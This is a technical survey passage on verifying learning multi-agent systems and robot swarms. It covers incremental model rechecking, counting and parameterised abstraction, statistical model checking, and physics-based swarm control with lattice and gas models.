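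An algorithm is sound if the property holds whenever the algorithm reports success, and complete if every violation it reports is real. For invariance properties, this algorithm is both sound and complete. For response properties, it is sound but can raise false alarms. It is not sound for requirements about earlier events, such as "L never transmits unless it has received something first", because it doesn't examine what happened before the edit.

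In the worst case, the search takes as long as a full check, since one edit can make most of the joint plan newly reachable. But updating the table always takes less computation than rebuilding it.

Gordon has a much faster test for the case where learning generalises a transition in one shared plan. It never searches the plan at all. For an invariance property, it asks two questions:

- Did the previous check reach the state where the transition starts? If not, the edit is safe.
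- Do the newly permitted actions include a forbidden one? If not, the edit is safe.

Suppose the plan has a transition for the case where F and I deliver and L receives. If learning also lets F collect at this point, the new joint action isn't forbidden and the edit passes. If learning lets L transmit instead, the edit fails. The test is sound and complete because the transition already existed and leads to a state the previous check covered. The time it takes is at most proportional to the number of newly permitted actions times the number of forbidden ones, regardless of the plan's size.

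The test for response properties requires that none of the new actions is a trigger. It also requires that the new actions all be responses, but only if every action that already caused the transition is a response.

This is sound because we can turn any run that uses new actions into a run of the old plan by replacing each new action with an old one on the same transition, choosing one that is not a response if there is one. Every trigger in the resulting run gets a response, because the old plan meets the requirement. Restoring the new actions adds no triggers and removes no responses, so the run with new actions also meets the requirement.

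However, the test can reject harmless edits. Suppose F is delivering, I is receiving and L is pausing. Learning now lets L transmit here as well as pause, and either action takes L to its receiving state. The test rejects this edit because the new joint action includes a delivery by F, which is a trigger, even though L would receive at the next step.

### The half-billion-fold speedup

Gordon compared these methods with full rechecks on randomly generated plans for three agents. Each agent's plan had 25 or 45 states, and there were 12 joint actions. Three 45-state plans form a joint plan with 91,125 states and about 1.1 million table entries. She tested five invariance properties and five response properties, with six runs for each, on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. The table gives average times for the 45-state plans, including the time to form the joint plan where the method needs it.

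| Edit and property | Full recheck | Fastest incremental recheck | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edit to one agent's own plan, invariance | 0.40 s | 0.001 s | About 350 times |
| Random edit to one agent's own plan, response | 0.77 s | 0.09 s | About 8 times |
| Generalising one shared plan, invariance | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | About 100,000 times |
| Generalising one shared plan, response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | About 480 million times |

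The half-billion-fold speedup comes from the bottom row, where a full recheck took almost 48 minutes and the test took six microseconds. Gordon's general incremental algorithm took about 40 minutes on the same task, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the full recheck. The half-billion figure therefore applies only to one test, for one kind of edit and one kind of property, on a shared plan. For agents that edit their own plans, the comparable speedup for response properties was about eightfold.

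I also think comparing the fast test with the 48-minute full recheck overstates the speedup. The full recheck found every error, an average of 12,553 per run in these experiments, while the fast test only determines whether to avoid the edit. When random edits caused no errors, a full recheck of plans of the same size took 0.77 seconds. The fast test's six microseconds would still be roughly 130,000 times faster, although the two experiments used different edits.

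The fast test also gave many false alarms. A third of its predictions were wrong for the 25-state plans, and half were wrong for the 45-state plans. Gordon argues that an agent can try a long series of alternative edits in less time than one full recheck would take, which is a good answer if the agent has alternatives. Gordon also suggests running a slower check whenever the fast test rejects an edit, which would help if only one edit could get a rover out of trouble.

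She removed every trigger from the plans so that they would satisfy the response properties before learning. The properties held at the start only because there was never a trigger to respond to. The rate of false alarms could also be quite different for plans like the rovers', in which F delivers all the time.

### Growth and other limits

Ten agents with ten states each have ten billion joint states. If each agent also has two actions, there are 1,024 joint actions, and the full table has about ten trillion entries. The incremental algorithm doesn't remove this growth, because an edit to one state of one agent still affects the billion joint states that contain it, and the algorithm needs the whole table from before the edit.

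Other techniques can handle some very large models. Gordon mentions a system with 10¹²⁰ states that researchers had checked by 1994. But she notes that many such techniques apply only to certain systems, few are fully automatic, and none was designed for rechecking after learning. For large groups of identical agents, researchers can use a smaller abstract model instead.

Another option is to leave some agents out of the check. In *Incremental Verification and Synthesis of Discrete-Event Systems Guided by Counter-Examples*, Brandin, Malik and Malik verify subsystems, which they choose step by step using counterexamples and heuristics. With the rovers, suppose we ignore F's plan and let F collect or deliver at any time. I and L have six joint states, and the four reachable ones don't include the one where I is delivering and L is transmitting. The safety requirement therefore holds, and no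 edit to F's choice between collecting and delivering can break it. If this smaller model had shown a violation, the next step would have been to add F and check whether the violation was still possible.

Gordon's method also assumes that the agents act in step, and that each one either sees the actions its plan depends on or learns of them by message. If agent I misses a message and doesn't know that agent L is transmitting, its next state may differ from the one in the proof. Agents must take turns learning, and each can make only one edit at a time. The method also leaves out probabilities in the plans and deadlines in the properties.

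Above all, the checker must know what the edit was, so detecting a worn brake is a job for a runtime monitor.

### Repairing a plan

When a recheck fails, Gordon's agents can undo the edit and try another, or keep it and repair the plan in some other way. She leaves the repair itself to future work. Years later, in an interview with Muehlhauser, she named self-repair as the critical topic for trustworthy adaptive systems.

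The damaged transmitter shows why repair is hard. L can no longer transmit, and I is waiting for it to do so. The obvious repair, letting I move to its delivering state when F delivers while L pauses, fails the recheck. It allows a loop in which I delivers while L is pausing and L returns to its transmitting state without having received anything, so F keeps delivering and L never receives.

The repair works if L first changes its plan to go straight from its transmitting state to its receiving state when L pauses and I receives. Both requirements still hold after that edit. The change to I's plan then passes the recheck too, and from then on I delivers to a receiving L every third step. Agents that make and check one edit at a time would therefore accept the repair in one order and reject it in the other. They would also need a reason to try L's edit, since it doesn't get any samples delivered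 on its own.

A strategy may also need repair when its requirements change. *Incremental Control Synthesis for Robotics in the Presence of Temporal Logic Specifications* presents algorithms that update a robot's existing strategy when its safety or liveness requirements change, instead of building a new one from scratch. Annotations on the strategy make repeated changes easier.

### Later work

Gordon published her account of the safe operators and incremental rechecks again, under the name Spears, in *Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents* (2006). She told Muehlhauser that David Musliner, Michael Pelican and Robert Goldman began building on the incremental rechecks in 2005. Their system, CIRCA, creates controllers that must react within hard time limits, so it handles deadlines, which Gordon's plans leave out.

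The group had already combined construction with model checking. In 2001, Goldman, Musliner and Pelican described how CIRCA checks each partial controller during construction and uses any failure to guide the search for a better one. These checks repeat much of the same work because each partial controller is much like the one before. In *Incremental Verification for On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis*, Musliner, Pelican and Goldman (2006) keep information from one check to the next and report up to 97% less time to construct a controller. That is at most about 33 times faster, far below half a billion, but the figure covers the whole job of building a controller.

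Timing also caused difficulties. In *A Loop Acceleration Technique to Speed Up Verification of Automatically-Generated Plans*, Goldman, Pelican and Musliner found that CIRCA's normally efficient checker could perform extremely badly on certain interacting cycles of states. Their technique recognises these cycles during the check and avoids expanding them step by step.

In *Designing adaptive systems using teleo-reactive agents*, Smith, Sanders and Winter ask whether a system recovers from a change, rather than whether a property survives it, as Gordon does. They define a set of legitimate states, in which the system works as intended. A system adapts to a disturbance if, after being pushed out of those states, it is certain to return in a finite number of steps, provided the disturbance doesn't happen again. A stricter version of the definition sets a maximum number of steps.

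In one example, a program uses one of two servers, and that server fails. If the program is idle, it can switch to the other server in one step, so it adapts. If it is waiting for a reply, its plan has no way to switch, so it waits forever. The analysis exposes this design flaw, which a timeout would fix. A program that can only call for maintenance and wait for somebody to fix the server does not count as adaptive.

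Only one of the two responses to the damaged transmitter meets this definition. Suppose a legitimate state is one from which samples can still get to L. If L only deletes its transmit action, the team never returns to such a state, even though both of Gordon's requirements hold. If the two further edits are also made, I delivers to a receiving L within five steps from any starting state.

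## Verifying a swarm of large or unknown size

A checker can list every joint state of two rovers and a lander, but not of a hundred robots. However, the robots in a swarm all run the same program. If two identical robots swap places, the swarm can do exactly what it could do before, so the checker needs to examine only one of the two arrangements. This symmetry makes it possible to check some very large swarms, and it sometimes lets a single proof cover every possible number of robots.

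### Counting the robots in each state

Suppose each of 100 robots is searching, carrying or resting. A model that tracks every robot has 3¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. *Counting abstraction* replaces them with three numbers that add up to 100, for example 60 searching, 30 carrying and 10 resting. To see how many such combinations there are, imagine the robots in a row with two dividers between the three groups. The row has 102 places, and we choose two of them for the dividers:

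(102 × 101) / 2 = 5,151

With *n* robots and *k* states, the number of combinations is (n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!). For a fixed *k*, this number grows as a power of *n*, while the number of joint states grows exponentially.

Counting the robots in each state is enough if the robots' rules and the requirement depend only on those counts, as in "at most ten robots carry at once". But the counts don't show which robot is which. If ten robots are resting at every moment, they could be the same ten all day, while the other ninety run out of battery. To check that every robot eventually rests, we can track one robot and count how many of the other 99 are in each state, which takes 3 × 5,050 = 15,150 states. If all the robots start in the same state, whatever holds for the tracked robot holds for each of them.

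Losing positions matters more, because without them a model can't represent a near-collision or a robot that drives out of radio range. Putting them back undoes most of the reduction in states. A robot on a 5 × 5 grid with four directions and two modes has 200 states. For three such robots, counting reduces eight million joint states to about 1.35 million, and for 100 robots it still leaves roughly 10⁸¹ combinations.

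### The alpha algorithm with two and three robots

A robot under the alpha algorithm turns back when it loses contact. Dixon and colleagues wanted to know whether every robot is in contact again and again, so they needed the robots' positions.

The robots moved on a square grid, and a robot that drove off one edge reappeared at the opposite one. Each robot's radio reached the eight squares around it, and a robot sidestepped if the square ahead was occupied. When the robots moved simultaneously, two robots met the requirement on every grid from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. Three robots did not meet it on either grid tested, 5 × 5 or 6 × 6.

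On the 5 × 5 grid, the run in which one robot trails the other two forever takes only two steps to set up. Two robots drive north, one directly behind the other, while the third starts beside the rear robot and drives south. After one step, the third robot is two rows behind the rear robot and out of range. It turns round, but the gap stays at two rows. The two in front still have each other as neighbours, so neither turns back.

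Two changes to the settings did not help. With a radio range of two squares, three robots still failed in much the same way on all three grids checked. When each robot needed two neighbours instead of one, the researchers found a run in which all three robots end up driving north in search of the swarm, and none is ever in range of both the others.

Julien Nembrini, who developed the algorithm, had already described this weakness. If a single link joins a robot or a small group to the rest, that link can break without leaving any robot in the main group with too few neighbours. He designed his later beta algorithm to overcome this problem. Dixon and colleagues ran a separate simulation without the small grid and reproduced each kind of failure they had found with three simultaneously moving robots.

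They proved that a failing run carries over to every larger grid if it doesn't depend on the wrap-around. Successful checks do not carry over to larger grids or to more robots. The two-robot checks took under a second and some of the three-robot checks took over an hour, while earlier simulations had typically used 40 robots. Exhaustive search was therefore good at finding a flaw here, but it could not have shown that a realistic swarm had none.

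### A foraging swarm of 100 to 500 robots

Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, left the robots' positions out of their model and checked a far larger swarm. Their robots search for food, grab it, deposit it at a nest and rest, or go home without food if they take too long. The model counts the robots in each of these five states. Equations update these counts using fixed probabilities, such as an 80% chance per step that a robot grabs food it has found.

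Each delivery brings the swarm 250 units of energy. A robot spends 50 units per step while searching or grabbing, 4 while returning home and 2 while resting. In simulations with 100 robots, the swarm gained energy if the chance of finding food in each step was above 0.5, and lost energy if it was lower.

The researchers then used PRISM to find the probability that the swarm's energy stays at or above its starting level from 2,000 seconds until the end of the run at 10,000 seconds. They let the number of robots range from 100 to 500 and the chance of finding food from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and PRISM returned a probability of 0.59.

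The 0.59 is probably the share of settings under which the swarm keeps its energy, rather than a 59% chance of success. This reading fits the simulations quite well. The equations describe average flows between states, so each combination of settings seems to lead to only one course of events. For a particular swarm with a known chance of finding food, the model would predict either success or failure, although a real swarm's outcome could also depend on luck.

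Konur and colleagues also round the counts to whole robots, which can matter when few robots are in a state. If four robots are searching and each has a 10% chance of finding food, the average number still searching after one step is 3.6. That rounds to four, so in the model no robot finds food until the search times out. The model also leaves out the time robots spend avoiding each other, so it can't predict how crowding would affect a swarm of 500.

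Some other results are firmer. When food became steadily scarcer, the swarm's energy started at two million units and never fell below 1.9 million for any of the sizes considered. In a version where robots use recent successes to decide when to stop resting, the probability that at least ten robots were always searching after 2,000 seconds was 0.99 over a range of settings.

In a longer article in 2012, the three researchers used both a counting model and models of individual robots. Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) report in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* that the 2012 experiments were feasible only for fewer than four robots. That limit presumably applies to the individual models, since the counting model had already handled 500 robots.

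### One proof for every size

Engineers often don't know how many robots a swarm will have. *Parameterised verification* aims to show that a property φ holds for every size from some minimum *m* upwards:

for all n ≥ m, S(n) satisfies φ

Here S(n) is the swarm with *n* robots, and *m* is the number of different robots that appear in φ. No algorithm can solve this problem in every case, but *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives a procedure that works for some swarms.

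The model assumes that every robot is a copy of one template, and that the template and the environment each have finitely many states. A robot can act alone, interact with the environment, or join a step that all the robots take together.

The procedure starts with a model even coarser than counting. It tracks the *m* robots that the property mentions, and for all the others it records only which states contain at least one robot. The three states from before have seven non-empty sets, so one tracked robot and any number of others need only 21 combinations, not counting the environment. When a robot leaves a state, the model allows both that others remain there and that it was the last one.

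If the property holds in this coarse model, it holds for every swarm with more than *m* robots. If it fails in the model, it may still hold for those swarms, because the model allows behavior that a finite swarm cannot produce. For example, robots can keep leaving the resting state forever without any returning.

In that case the procedure looks for a *cutoff*, a size *c* that gives the same verdict as every larger size. To establish one, it compares the real swarm of *c* robots with a coarse model that tracks *c* − 1. Two conditions must hold:

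- Whatever the robots mentioned in the property can do in the coarse model, they can also do in the real swarm of *c* robots.
- Additional robots never block a step that the whole swarm must take together, because each of them can always reach a state from which it can join in.

If both conditions hold, checking the sizes from *m* to *c* settles the matter for all sizes.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, with a radio range of one square. They set α to 2, which seems to include the robot itself, since two robots in range of each other count as connected. Their requirement was slightly stronger than Dixon and colleagues', because each robot also had to know that it would be connected again and again.

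The coarse model failed, and the procedure then took about nine minutes to establish a cutoff of three. A single robot fails because it has no neighbours. Two robots succeed, and three fail. Because the cutoff is three, the algorithm fails for every swarm of three or more. Direct checks could not have shown this. Checking five robots took 197 seconds, and the check for seven ran out of time.

"Fails" means that at least one run violates the requirement, and such runs could be very rare in a large swarm. The model also has no collision avoidance, so any number of robots can share a square. The result holds mathematically for every swarm size, but a thousand robots on 25 squares isn't a realistic model of a thousand robots in a building.

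### When there is no cutoff

The search for a cutoff may never end, because some swarms have none. Suppose robots pair up at the start of a shift to carry crates, and every robot must have a partner. This requirement holds for every even number of robots and fails for every odd number, so no swarm size settles the result for all larger swarms.

A cutoff can also be too large to use. If a charging station has 50 bays and robots must never find it full, the requirement holds for up to 50 robots and fails from 51 onwards. The cutoff is 51, but a checker that runs out of time at seven robots cannot check a swarm of that size directly.

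The available verification procedures depend on how the robots interact. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) had already given cutoffs for some systems, but without interactions between a single agent and the environment. *A Cutoff Technique for the Verification of Parameterised Interpreted Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio) covers a different class, in which each action belongs to exactly one state. Robots under the alpha algorithm fall outside that class because they can drive forward from many states.

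### Robots that join or leave

A proof that covers every swarm size still applies when a swarm loses robots between missions, for example when three of 40 break down and the swarm restarts with 37. A change during a mission is harder to handle because the 2015 model starts all robots together in the same initial state, but a robot that joined later would be in that state when the others were well into their work.

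We can sometimes treat a robot that joins late as one that was present from the start but waited, because the model lets a robot stay in the same state while others act. But a waiting robot blocks any step that all robots must take together, and the model of the alpha algorithm has such a step after every phase. A robot that breaks down can cause the same problem, since it becomes inactive but stays in the model.

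In *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues define a model in which agents can join and leave while the system runs, and a logic for stating the system's requirements. To use the older kind of proof when an agent joins late, engineers would have to show that the late start makes no difference, or restart the swarm.

### Clocks that change continuously

Schupp and colleagues modelled a swarm as a hybrid system, which, unlike the models so far, includes quantities that change continuously. They used *reachability analysis*, which computes a set that contains every state the system could reach. If that set contains no bad state, the system is safe. The set may also contain states the system can't reach, so the analysis can raise false alarms.

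Their example is a swarm whose robots come to flash their lights in unison, like some fireflies. This is learning only in a loose sense, because the robots follow a fixed rule. Each robot has a clock that rises steadily from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and resets its clock to 0. Every other robot then multiplies its own clock by a factor α (unrelated to the threshold in the alpha algorithm). If the result is at least 1, that robot also resets its clock to 0, and from then on the two flash together.

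Suppose two robots start with clocks at 0 and 0.5, and α = 1.3. After half a time unit, the second robot flashes, and the first robot's clock jumps from 0.5 to 0.65. The first robot then flashes 0.35 time units later, and the second robot's clock jumps from 0.35 to 0.455. The process continues in this way until the robots synchronise at the ninth flash.

The straightforward models soon became too large. The best of the four needed more than two minutes for seven robots and did not finish for eight. These checks also stopped after 20 mode changes, too early to show that the whole swarm synchronises.

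The researchers then computed each robot's clock range separately and constructed joint states only when the analysis reached them. This saved much work but lost the relation between the clocks. For example, an analysis might record only that one clock is between 0 and 0.5 when the other reaches 1, although it must be exactly 0.5. If such a range includes the point at which a robot would reset, the analysis has to follow both the case where it resets and the case where it does not. Giving every robot an extra variable for elapsed time restored the lost relation, and merging transitions with the same effect removed further duplicates. With these changes, the researchers proved synchronisation for 280 robots in just under four minutes.

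However, those robots started with exactly known clock values. Nothing in the example is random, so for each swarm size the proof covers little more than one course of events, which a simulation could also have followed. Real clocks are always slightly uncertain. When the starting values could be anywhere in an interval of one hundredth of a cycle, the analysis succeeded for two robots but failed for three, although it had succeeded for 280 with exact values. With three robots, it still had thousands of branches to follow when it reached the one-minute limit. Wider intervals and other values of α gave the same result. The example also leaves out movement and assumes that every robot sees every flash.

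### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

*Statistical model checking* avoids exhaustive search by running a probabilistic model many times and counting the runs that meet the requirement. For example, the cutoff result shows that a robot can get lost in a swarm of 40 robots under the alpha algorithm. Simulated runs could show how often this happens within, say, 10,000 seconds.

If the runs are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of them:

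N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error. For an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence, we need 738 runs. For at most one percentage point with the same confidence, we need 18,445 runs, because making the error five times smaller takes 25 times as many. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of robots, although each run takes longer to simulate when there are more of them.

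Showing that a failure is rare takes far more runs. If none of *N* runs fails, we can say with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below about 3/*N*. To support a target of 10⁻⁷, like the one in the drone framework, we would need about 30 million runs without a failure. Even that many runs would only limit the probability of failure and couldn't establish that it never happens.

The method also needs a probability for every choice the robots make. The alpha algorithm's random turns are easy to simulate, but Gordon does not specify how the rovers choose among permitted actions, so their behavior cannot be sampled until someone adds probabilities. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt use both exhaustive and statistical checking on an ant-inspired algorithm for flying vehicles that search for a target. Combining the two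 makes sense because exhaustive checking can find a rare failure that thousands of random runs would miss, while statistical checking can handle models too large to search exhaustively.

### When the robots learn different behaviour

Once robots learn from their own experience, they may no longer be identical, and swapping two of them can change what the swarm does. The effect on counting depends on how many kinds of behaviour there are and whether anyone knew of them in advance. The table uses the earlier example of 100 robots with three states each.

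| What the robots may do | States in the model |
|---|---|
| All follow the same rules | 5,151 |
| Two groups of 50, each with its own rules | About 1.8 million |
| Each robot can switch between two known sets of rules | About 97 million |
| Ten groups of ten, each with its own rules | About 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Every robot has its own rules | About 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

The robots in the third row still count as identical, because the set of rules a robot is using becomes part of its state. Each robot then has six possible states instead of three, and every robot has the same six. A swarm can therefore adapt a good deal without losing its symmetry, as long as the designers listed the alternative sets of rules beforehand.

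A model of the average robot can give inaccurate results when robots learn different behaviours. Suppose half the foraging robots learn to find food with a probability of 0.8 per step, while the other half drop to 0.2. The average probability is still 0.5, but the good searchers need a mean of 1.25 steps to find food and the poor ones need five. The mean across the swarm is 3.125 steps, compared with two for a robot whose probability is 0.5. The model would therefore underestimate the energy the swarm spends on searching, even though it uses the correct average probability.

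In parameterised verification, a template can permit several actions in the same state. If a property holds for every swarm of robots that choose freely among those actions, it also holds when each robot learns to use only some of them, even if different robots learn to use different subsets. The reason is the same as for Gordon's deletions. The proof no longer applies if even one robot learns an action outside the template. A property that fails for the template may still hold after learning. For example, robots that learned to avoid certain turns might stay together, although the alpha algorithm does not guarantee this in general.

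Designers can also provide several templates. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) studies agents with different roles when the number of agents is unknown, and gives cutoff procedures for three classes of interaction. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the question to any number of agents that combine neural networks with symbolic methods. Robots that all run the same trained network are still copies of one template, but they soon stop being copies if each robot continues to train its own network.

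The models that track every robot don't depend on symmetry. Dixon and colleagues' model could give each robot its own rules without adding states, but it is limited to very few robots. Schupp and colleagues could give each robot its own α, but if learning made α uncertain, the analysis would have to follow even more cases.

Statistical model checking handles differences between robots best, because a simulator can run 40 different controllers almost as easily as 40 copies of one. But the estimate applies only to the controllers that were simulated, so if a robot then learns something new, the engineers need another 18,445 runs for the same precision. They could instead include the learning process in the simulation. The estimate would then cover whatever the robots learn there, but it would still depend on the simulated robots having the same kinds of experience as the real ones.

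## Predicting swarm behaviour with models from physics

The methods so far start with a program for the robots and then work out what a group running it will do. William and Diana Spears instead chose the program so that the group would move like a physical system whose behaviour physicists can already predict. Diana Spears also studied the rovers and the lander, under the name Diana Gordon. They called their approach physicomimetics, or artificial physics. *Physicomimetics*, the 2012 book they edited, recommends copying physics because physical systems do no more work than necessary and because simple equations can describe what a complex system does as a whole.

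### Robots as particles

Spears, Spears and colleagues (2004), in *Distributed, Physics-Based Control of Swarms of Vehicles*, use virtual forces to arrange robots in a regular grid. Each robot measures the distance and direction of its neighbours and calculates the force that each neighbour would exert on it if both were particles. It adds these forces together and moves as if they were real. Between robots *i* and *j* at distance *r*, the strength of the force is

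F = G m_i m_j / r^p, up to a maximum of F_max

Here m_i and m_j are the robots' virtual masses, *G* sets the overall strength of the force, and *p* sets how quickly it weakens with distance. Robots closer together than the desired spacing *R* repel each other, and robots between *R* and 1.5*R* apart attract each other. Beyond 1.5*R* the force is zero.

The standard settings are masses of 1, p = 2, R = 50, G = 1,200 and F_max = 1, which give these forces:

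| Distance between two robots | Calculation | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,200 / 400 = 3, which exceeds the maximum | 1, pushing apart |
| 40 | 1,200 / 1,600 | 0.75, pushing apart |
| 60 | 1,200 / 3,600 | 0.33, pulling together |
| 80 | Beyond the cut-off at 75 | 0 |

In each time step Δt, a robot's velocity changes by FΔt/m and its position by vΔt. Virtual friction slows the robots until they settle, and a speed limit keeps their motion within what the hardware can do.

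These rules produce a triangular lattice, in which each robot has six neighbours at distance *R*. Six points spaced evenly on a circle of radius *R* are also *R* from the points next to them. A robot and its six neighbours can therefore all have the right spacing at once, and the same pattern can continue in every direction. Next-nearest neighbours are √3 *R* (about 1.73*R*) apart, which is beyond the cut-off, so they don't pull on each other and squeeze the lattice.

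The intended use was a swarm of tiny aircraft that drop from a canister and spread out into a sensing grid. In simulation, 200 particles started in a tight bunch, pushed each other apart, and formed a lattice within 1,000 time steps. To assess its quality, the researchers drew lines between pairs of particles and measured the angles between the lines. In a perfect lattice, every angle is a multiple of 60°. The average error over 40 runs was 5.6°, compared with 15° for a random arrangement. The example lattice in the paper has a flaw near the centre and a ragged edge.

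### How a lattice repairs itself

The *potential energy* of a formation is the work it would take to push every particle into its place against the virtual forces. Left alone, the particles move so that this energy falls, and friction removes the speed they gain. A disturbance raises the energy again, so the same forces that built the lattice push the particles back into it, without any robot having to detect the damage or plan a repair.

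Spears and colleagues tested a lattice of 99 particles by removing 50 at random, in three rounds. The lattice became smaller but kept its structure. It also recovered from a simulated gust of wind that bent it slightly. The forces alone could not restore it after gusts strong enough to distort its outline, so the researchers relied on the global observer they had proposed in 1999 for those cases.

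Diana Spears told Muehlhauser that such repairs are the best available locally but not necessarily for the whole formation. For example, to make square lattices, the researchers used two types of particle, with a spacing of *R* between unlike particles and √2 *R* between like ones. The particles formed good squares locally, but large faults split the formation into blocks that did not line up. To fix this, the researchers let a particle with a very close neighbour occasionally switch type at random. The particle would then often move away from its neighbour and fill a gap elsewhere. Allowing these switches reduced the average angular error from 12.8° to 4.9°.

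### The force at which a formation melts

With the standard settings, several particles often settled at the same lattice point, in clusters averaging about 2.5 particles. Spears and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because if one particle fails, another is already in its place. When they gradually lowered *G*, the clusters stayed about the same size until *G* reached 700, and by 600 every particle was on its own. They had expected the clusters to shrink gradually, but the change resembled a solid melting into a liquid.

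We can calculate where it happens by comparing two forces. Suppose particles A and B share the centre of a hexagon, with one particle at each corner.

1. B pushes A away with the maximum force, F_max, because the two are almost touching.
2. If A starts to leave through the gap between two corner particles, those two push it back and the two on the opposite side pull it back. Each exerts a force of G/R^p at 30° to A's path, so only √3/2 of that force acts along the path. The other two corner particles are at right angles to the path and make no difference.
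3. The total force holding A in place is therefore 4 × (√3/2) × G/R^p = 2√3 G/R^p.

The cluster breaks up when the push exceeds the hold. The two are equal at

G_t = F_max R^p / (2√3)

With the standard settings, the predicted value is 2,500 / 3.46, or 722. In simulations with 200 particles, the change occurred at 687. The researchers tried 18 combinations of *R*, *p* and F_max. The predictions ranged from 36 to 289,000, and every observed value was within 6% of its prediction.

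The number of robots does not appear in the formula, because each robot responds only to its near neighbours. Adding or losing robots should therefore not change the threshold. The exhaustive checks of the alpha algorithm did not give a result that was independent of the number of robots.

A second calculation gives the value of *G* at which the initial bunch has the most potential energy:

G_V = F_max R^p (2 − 1.5^(1−p))^(p/(1−p))

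A bunch with more energy spreads further and settles into a better lattice. For the standard settings, the formula gives 1,406, and the researchers had already found by trial and error that values between 1,200 and 1,400 worked best. Designers can use the two formulas to choose *G* without running simulations. The best value is about 0.9 G_t for a formation of separate robots and about 1.8 G_t for a formation of clusters.

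Clusters are a serious problem for a safety requirement, though. Spears and colleagues count particles as clustered when they are within a fifth of *R*, so with a desired spacing of 50, clustered particles are less than 10 apart. Simulated particles can even share a point because they have no size, but aircraft cannot. Setting *G* below G_t does not rule out close pairs, because the researchers recorded the transition when the average cluster size fell below 1.5, which is the average when half the particles are still in pairs. They state that the simulation leaves out collisions and that anyone who needs a guarantee against them must model them separately.

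### A trial with seven robots

The same paper reports a trial with seven small wheeled robots that ran identical software. Before every move, each robot scanned all round for its neighbours with infrared sensors on a rotating head. The desired spacing was 23 inches (58 cm). The researchers used their theory to set *G* to 270, about 1.8 times the transition value of 153 for that spacing.

In all ten runs, the robots started from random positions and formed a hexagon with one robot in the middle after about seven cycles of sensing and moving. Their final spacing was between 20.5 and 26 inches, within about 13% of the target. The sensors alone had an error of 10%. In another ten runs, the hexagon then moved about a foot towards a lit window in 13 cycles.

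The robots needed no tuning by trial and error, which is impressive. But each scan took 22 seconds, so they moved very slowly, and there were only seven of them, just enough to fill one hexagon. The trial did not test whether a large swarm of real robots would melt at the predicted value, or whether faster robots would keep their distance.

### Sweeping a corridor like a gas

A lattice is a poor formation for searching a street or corridor with large obstacles. In *Two Formal Gas Models For Multi-Agent Sweeping and Obstacle Avoidance*, Kerr, Spears and colleagues explain that when a lattice of robots meets a building, the robots that pass on the left can't sense those that pass on the right. The two halves never rejoin, so no robot searches the area behind the building. A gas would flow round the building and expand to fill the space behind it.

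In *Fluid-Like Swarms with Predictable Macroscopic Behavior*, Spears, Kerr and Spears therefore model each robot as a gas particle. The robots sweep from one end of a corridor to the other and back. They have no map and don't need to exchange messages. Each robot can sense nearby robots and walls, and has a compass that shows which way to go.

The model comes from *kinetic theory*, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a gas from the random motion of its particles. A robot keeps a constant velocity until it has a virtual collision, in which its software gives it a new velocity as though it had bounced. A virtual *temperature* sets how fast the robots move. To drive the swarm forward, the software treats the corridor's side walls as moving towards the goal, so a robot that bounces off a wall picks up some of the wall's speed.

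The theory makes three predictions about the group. The simplest is that robots spreading through a closed space without a goal should end up evenly distributed. If there are *n* robots and the space has *c* equal cells, each cell should contain *n/c* robots on average.

The second prediction is the average speed. In a gas at temperature *T*, the probability of a particular velocity is proportional to e^(−mv²/2kT), where *k* is a physical constant and *m* a robot's mass. To get from velocities to speeds, we add up all the directions in which a robot could have speed *v*. In two dimensions these velocities form a ring with circumference 2πv, so the probability density for speed is

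f(v) = (m v / kT) e^(−mv²/2kT)

Multiplying by *v* and integrating gives the average:

⟨v⟩ = ¼ √(8πkT/m)

Because of the square root, quadrupling the temperature doubles the average speed.

The third prediction is how fast robots move along the corridor in each lane. Take the case where one wall moves at speed v_wall and the opposite wall stands still. In a steady flow with constant viscosity and no other forces, the equation for the forward speed v_y at distance *x* from the still wall reduces to d²v_y/dx² = 0. The solution is a straight line. The speed is zero at the still wall and v_wall at the moving one, so in a corridor of width *D*

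v_y = (x/D) v_wall

If the wall speed is 4 and we divide the corridor into eight equal lanes, the middle of the lane nearest the moving wall is 15/16 of the way across, so its robots should average a speed of 15/16 × 4 = 3.75. The next lane should average 3.25, and so on down to 0.25 beside the still wall. If both walls move at speed 4, as in the full sweeping task, every lane should average 4.

### How well the theory matched the simulation

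Spears and colleagues tested each prediction by changing one parameter (the number of robots, the temperature or the wall speed). They ran the simulation 20 times at each of eight values, with new random starting positions and velocities each time. They repeated this with obstacles covering from 0% to 50% of the area, in steps of 10%, although the theory assumes no obstacles.

| Prediction | Error without obstacles | Error with obstacles |
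|---|---|---|
| Robots per cell | Under 10% once the swarm is large enough, and very low from about 300 robots | Still under 10% with half the area covered |
| Average speed | Under 2% | Still under 2% with half the area covered |
| Speed in each lane | Generally under 20%, and lower when the walls move faster | Rises steeply |

The predicted lane speeds don't match the simulation even in an empty corridor, because the theory assumes that robots never move backwards. In the simulation some do, since each bounce is partly random, so the lane predicted to average 3.75 was slower. Using more robots might not fix this, since Kerr and colleagues had used 3,000 robots instead of 300 and still found errors of up to nearly 20%. Obstacles turn more robots back and make the error much larger.

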